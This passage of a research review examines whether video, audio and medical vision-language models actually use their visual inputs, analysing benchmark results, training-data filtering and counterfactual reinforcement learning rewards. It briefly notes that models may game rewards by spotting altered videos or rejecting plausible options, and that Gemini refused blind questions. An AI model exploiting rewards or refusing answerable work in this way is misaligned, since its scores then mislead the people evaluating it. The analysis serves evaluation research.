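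The test has 400 phrases from 100 videos, and guessing scores 25% on each version. In the last column, a model gets credit only if it answers all four versions correctly, which would happen 0.4% of the time by guessing. The first column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained a small probe to match sounds and pictures from the same interval.

| Model | Probe matching | Original | Sound exchanged | Pictures exchanged | Both exchanged | All four right |
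|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 78.6% | 85.8% | 71.8% | 53.8% | 81.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 28.3% | 76.5% | 47.3% | 30.8% | 71.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 20.0% | 58.5% | 33.3% | 21.0% | 50.3% | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 14.1% | 52.0% | 31.3% | 17.0% | 43.8% | 0.5% |

All four models do far better on the original pairs of sound and picture, so a test using only original pairs would overstate how well they match the two. The models rank in the same order on the probe as on the test. Four models are too few to establish a link, and the probes used clips of different lengths, but the order fits the idea that a model answers better when its internal states connect simultaneous sounds and pictures.

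Every model also does 12 to 18 points worse when the pictures move than when the sound moves, although the correct answer is the same either way. This is probably because each exchange affects only a short stretch, five seconds in the "until Christmas" clip. When the sound moves, the phrase lands in the middle of the bedroom footage, and the frames before and after it probably show the bedroom too. When the pictures move, the bedroom appears for five seconds between frames that probably still show the bearded man. A model that locates the phrase only roughly would then be right in the first case and wrong in the second. If so, longer exchanges should narrow the gap, but they would not help a model that ignored the pairing altogether.

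## What changes when models are trained to use their inputs

If changing only the training data or reward stops a model from failing, its architecture was not the only cause. Some small experiments already suggest that training can remove such failures. For example, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL could not detect swapped frames before training, but afterwards detected almost all of them in scenes of the same kind. A failure that persists after training is weaker evidence about the architecture, because the training may have been too short or of the wrong kind.

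Higher scores also need checking, because a model may have learned how the test's questions are built rather than how to use the picture. The two are hard to tell apart when researchers train and test on questions from the same source.

### Removing questions that need no video

If questions with textual clues teach a model to rely on text, removing them from its training data should help. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried this on Video-R1-260K, a popular set of 263,071 training questions about videos and still images. They gave GPT-5-mini each question and its answer options without the video or image, and deleted the 81,361 questions it got right. One deleted question was what a person relies on for support while descending a cliff, for which "a rope" is a safe guess. GPT-5-mini had only one attempt at each question, so, as with B-Clean, lucky guesses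 must have removed some good questions too.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 69% with reinforcement learning. They compared the resulting model with Video-R1, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model on the full set. The table gives average accuracy on three video tests built by others: VideoMME, VideoMMMU and MMVU.

| Training | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
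|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| All questions (Video-R1) | 52.0% | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| Filtered questions | 56.8% | 58.5% | 59.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 6.2 points is the gap between the last two rows at 64 frames. Video-R1 scored 3.9 points below the starting model, so only 2.3 points of that gain are an improvement on the starting model.

The textual clues may not have caused the damage. Video-R1 had supervised training on written-out reasoning before its reinforcement learning, and the filtered model apparently did not. Two thirds of the 6.2-point gap comes from MMVU, a test of college-level knowledge, where Video-R1 scored 9.4 points below the starting model. A version with only the supervised training was already 7.2 points below the starting model, so that training could account for most of that loss. Isolating the filter's effect would require training the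 same starting model in the same way on the full set and on a random 69% of it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter filters that combine the verdicts of three models. At 32 frames, the model scored 58.9% when trained on 61% of the questions and 58.2% when trained on 56%, so removing more questions did not steadily help. They argue that filtered training helps a model benefit from extra frames, but between 16 and 64 frames their trained model gained 2.7 points and the untrained model gained 2.6.

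The filter could even create a new shortcut. GPT-5-mini's choice is wrong in every multiple-choice question that remains, so a model could learn to reject the option that sounds most plausible. That would raise its chance of guessing correctly on a four-option question from 25% to 33%. The habit would also help on the test questions that need the video, because the researchers used GPT-5-mini to select those too. It would hurt on the other test questions, but the trained model seems to have improved on those as well, since at 64 frames it gained 2.3 points on the full tests and 1.6 on the questions that need the video. The habit therefore can't explain the whole gain, but some of the gain came on questions that a model can answer from text. Testing the trained model without the video would help to show what it had learned.

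### Four questions about one picture

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) kept the picture fixed and varied the question. They took 540 images from 21 public tests and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. The *Question-Guided* version is a harder rewrite of the original question. The *Subquestion-Guided* version combines several simpler questions about the picture, and the *Multi-Signal* version combines the original question with simpler ones from a longer chat. Gemini wrote the *Vision-Grounded* version from the picture alone. Eleven models answered the questions with the picture, and six open ones also answered without it.

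| Model | Original | Question-Guided | Subquestion-Guided | Multi-Signal | Vision-Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 47.8% | 54.3% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 45.7% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no picture | 8.7% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 19.1% | 22.6% | 29.1% | 10.0% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal, no picture | 5.2% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 3.0% |

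The totals for the stronger models are uncertain. On the Vision-Grounded questions, Claude's published total is 31.6%, but its published scores in the six subject categories average 47.6% when weighted by the number of questions. GPT-5 mini's published total is 33.3%, but its category scores average 49.3%. The same calculation reproduces the published totals of the five weakest models, so the mismatch affects any comparison between them and the stronger ones.

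Models probably scored lower on the new questions than on the original ones because the new questions are harder. Human reviewers corrected 43% of Gemini's own answers to the Vision-Grounded questions, compared with 12–22% for the other three versions. Singla and colleagues see the drop as a first sign that models had relied on the wording of the original questions. But without the picture, the six models answered only 5–9% of those questions correctly, so losing any help from the wording could have lowered their scores only slightly.

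Refusals may also have lowered the blind scores, as in a case Zhang and colleagues describe. VideoMME's developers had reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored less than 15% without the video, but it scored 41.4% when the prompt told it not to refuse.

Singla and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B separately on each kind of question, with 440 of the images for training and 100 for testing. The reward was 0.7 for a correct answer and 0.3 for proper formatting.

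| Trained and tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question-Guided | 22.2% | 39.3% |
| Subquestion-Guided | 26.1% | 49.4% |
| Multi-Signal | 34.0% | 60.7% |
| Vision-Grounded | 21.5% | 39.3% |

The improvement carried over to 200 questions from tests built by others, none of which had supplied training images. The untrained model scored 40.9% on these questions, the model trained on Question-Guided questions scored 58.4%, and the other three models scored between 48.6% and 52.6%.

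The gains therefore extend beyond the format trained on, but they don't establish that the models rely less on text. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain on their own questions may come from better formatting, and regard the outside questions as free of this problem. But they used the same answer-extraction rule and the same judge for both sets, so a model that had learned to finish its reasoning and state a clear answer would score higher on both. They don't report how the trained models perform without the pictures. If the models had learned to depend on pictures, the questions written from the picture alone should also have transferred best, but the rewritten originals transferred better.

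Whatever the models learned, the vision encoder's vectors already contained enough information for the higher scores, because the encoder stayed frozen throughout. The October 2026 study of 3D objects found the same when its researchers trained only the language part of a model.

### Rewarding the right change of answer

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, reward a model both for correct answers and for how its answers respond to a change in the video. For example, if a video of a woman opening a door is played backwards, she appears to close it, so the answer to "What is she doing?" should change but the answer to "What colour is the door?" should not.

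Counterfactual Relational Policy Optimization (CRPO) requires only a label for whether reversing or mirroring a video should change the answer, not the new answer itself. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, produces these labels in advance from the question, the options and the correct answer. Its labels matched human labels on 188 of 200 questions.

In training, the model writes eight answers for the original video and eight for the altered one. Let $c$ be 1 if an answer to the original is correct and 0 otherwise. Let $b$ be 1 if an answer to the altered video differs from the original correct answer when it should, or matches it when it should. Apart from a reward for formatting, the two kinds of answer earn

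$$R_{\text{original}} = c\,(1 + 0.3\,\bar{b}), \qquad R_{\text{altered}} = 0.5\,b\,(1 + 0.3\,\bar{c}),$$

where $\bar{b}$ and $\bar{c}$ are averages over the eight answers. If six of the eight original answers are correct and four of the eight altered ones respond as they should, each correct original answer earns 1.15 and each suitable altered one about 0.61. As in the refusal training, answers that beat their group's average become more likely.

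When the answer should change, this reward accepts any different answer, even a wrong one, so a model could learn to spot altered videos and say something else. To discourage this, 20% of the video questions are like the one about the door's colour, where a changed answer earns nothing. Du and colleagues also add a "None of the above" option, since the new correct answer may not be on the list. The 4-billion-parameter model chose it for about 25% of altered videos and a few percent of original ones. A model that follows the changed events would probably do this, but so would one that has learned to recognise altered videos.

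### What improves on DyBench

The same team built DyBench, a test of 1,507 video pairs. Both videos in a pair come with the same question but have different correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. The pairs show an action and its reversal, an object moving in different directions, or two events in opposite orders. The table compares versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. T-GRPO is an earlier method that adds a bonus when the model does at least as well with ordered frames as with shuffled ones.

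| Training | Reversible actions | Direction | Order of events | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 18.2% | 59.7% | 50.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 17.6% | 66.3% | 52.4% |
| T-GRPO | 74.3% | 20.0% | 67.6% | 54.5% |
| CRPO | 81.5% | 19.8% | 70.5% | 58.1% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 6.3% | 25.0% | 13.3% |

The CRPO model's score fell from 58.1% to 7.4% with a single frame, 13.2% with shuffled frames and 1.1% with text only. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest on the full videos at 71.7%, fell to between 6% and 8% in all three conditions. Scores below the guessing rate are unsurprising on a paired test like this. These controls are good evidence that the trained model uses frame order rather than just a learned pattern in DyBench's wording.

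The skill a model learns from CRPO may still be specific to the changes used in training. Accuracy on individual videos rose by 2.7 points for the originals, and the published averages imply a rise of about 5.9 points for the altered versions. CRPO's largest advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, 9.7 points, is on reversible actions, where DyBench reverses videos, as most of the training did. The pairs about the order of events are a better test because they join the same clips in opposite orders, a change the training never used. CRPO gained 10.8 points on these pairs, but ordinary reinforcement learning also gained 6.6. Results on direction barely improved even though the training included mirrored videos, possibly because mirroring would change the answers to only about 6% of the training questions.

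TimeBlind provides the strongest outside evidence, because other researchers built it, mostly from recorded or found videos. CRPO raised the share of instances with all four answers right from 27.8% to 36.0%, compared with 30.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 32.5% for T-GRPO. On the general tests VideoMME and MVBench, CRPO added 1 point or less, as one would expect if few of their questions depend on order.

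Extra computation doesn't explain the advantage. With the 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 50.2% on DyBench when it used twice as many answers per question, while CRPO reached 54.8%. The lead over T-GRPO is less certain. Du and colleagues argue that T-GRPO's bonus often has no effect, because every correct answer in a group gets the same bonus $C$ and training divides the rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

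$$\frac{(1+C)(c-\bar{c})}{(1+C)\,\sigma_c} = \frac{c-\bar{c}}{\sigma_c}.$$

Yet T-GRPO beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about 2 points on both DyBench and TimeBlind. Either the bonus has some effect, or two runs with equivalent rewards can differ by 2 points. In the second case, much of CRPO's lead of about 3.5 points over T-GRPO could be luck, and repeated runs would be needed to tell.

### Training on medical text alone

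In MedVLThinker, a 2025 project on medical reasoning, reinforcement learning on text-only questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on picture tests by 1.38%, while training on questions with pictures raised it by only 0.16%, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026). We wouldn't expect this if models learned to answer questions about pictures mainly by training with pictures. The MedVLThinker team suspected that the text questions were of better quality.

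This doesn't prove that the test questions can be answered without their pictures. The starting model could already process pictures, and training on text may have given it the medical knowledge to interpret them. Zafar and colleagues therefore tested the released models on 100 questions from each of four medical tests, with the right picture, a plain grey one, or one from another question in the same test. With the right pictures, the untrained model scored 56.5%, the text-trained one 56.2% and the picture-trained one 58.8%. The last two differ by about ten questions out of 400, which is within sampling error.

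In Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary for general readers, the same researchers highlight the text-trained model's results on PathVQA, a test of microscope images. The model scored 65% with the wrong images and 56% with the right ones, and the researchers conclude that the image had become a distraction. The difference is nine questions, and their 95% confidence interval for it includes zero.

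They also report that training with pictures made the model less sensitive to them. Swapping the picture changed 39.8% of the picture-trained model's answers, compared with 48.2% before training, and they conclude that the remaining 60% ignore the image. But an answer may stay the same because it is correct for both pictures, especially if the question is yes-or-no. On the radiology test VQA-RAD, the share of changed answers fell from 43% to 29%, while the accuracy gained from having the right picture grew from 9 points to 17. If every question were yes-or-no, each changed answer would be right with one picture and wrong with the other. Per 100 questions, the right picture would then have corrected 26 answers and made 17 wrong before training, and corrected 23 and made 6 wrong afterwards, so a larger share of the changes would have been improvements.

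PMC-VQA provides stronger evidence that the model learned a shortcut, because the picture-trained model had practised on questions from that collection.

| Test | Untrained: right picture | Untrained: grey picture | Picture-trained: right picture | Picture-trained: grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | 50% | 29% | 57% | 48% |
| PathVQA | 62% | 48% | 60% | 48% |
| SLAKE | 60% | 53% | 55% | 45% |
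| VQA-RAD | 54% | 44% | 63% | 44% |

After training, accuracy on PMC-VQA rose by 7 points with the right picture and by 19 with a grey one. The 19-point rise is too large to be explained by sampling error, even with only 100 questions. On the other three tests, the score with a grey picture stayed the same or fell. The model had evidently learned to answer PMC-VQA's questions from their wording, although every training question came with a picture.
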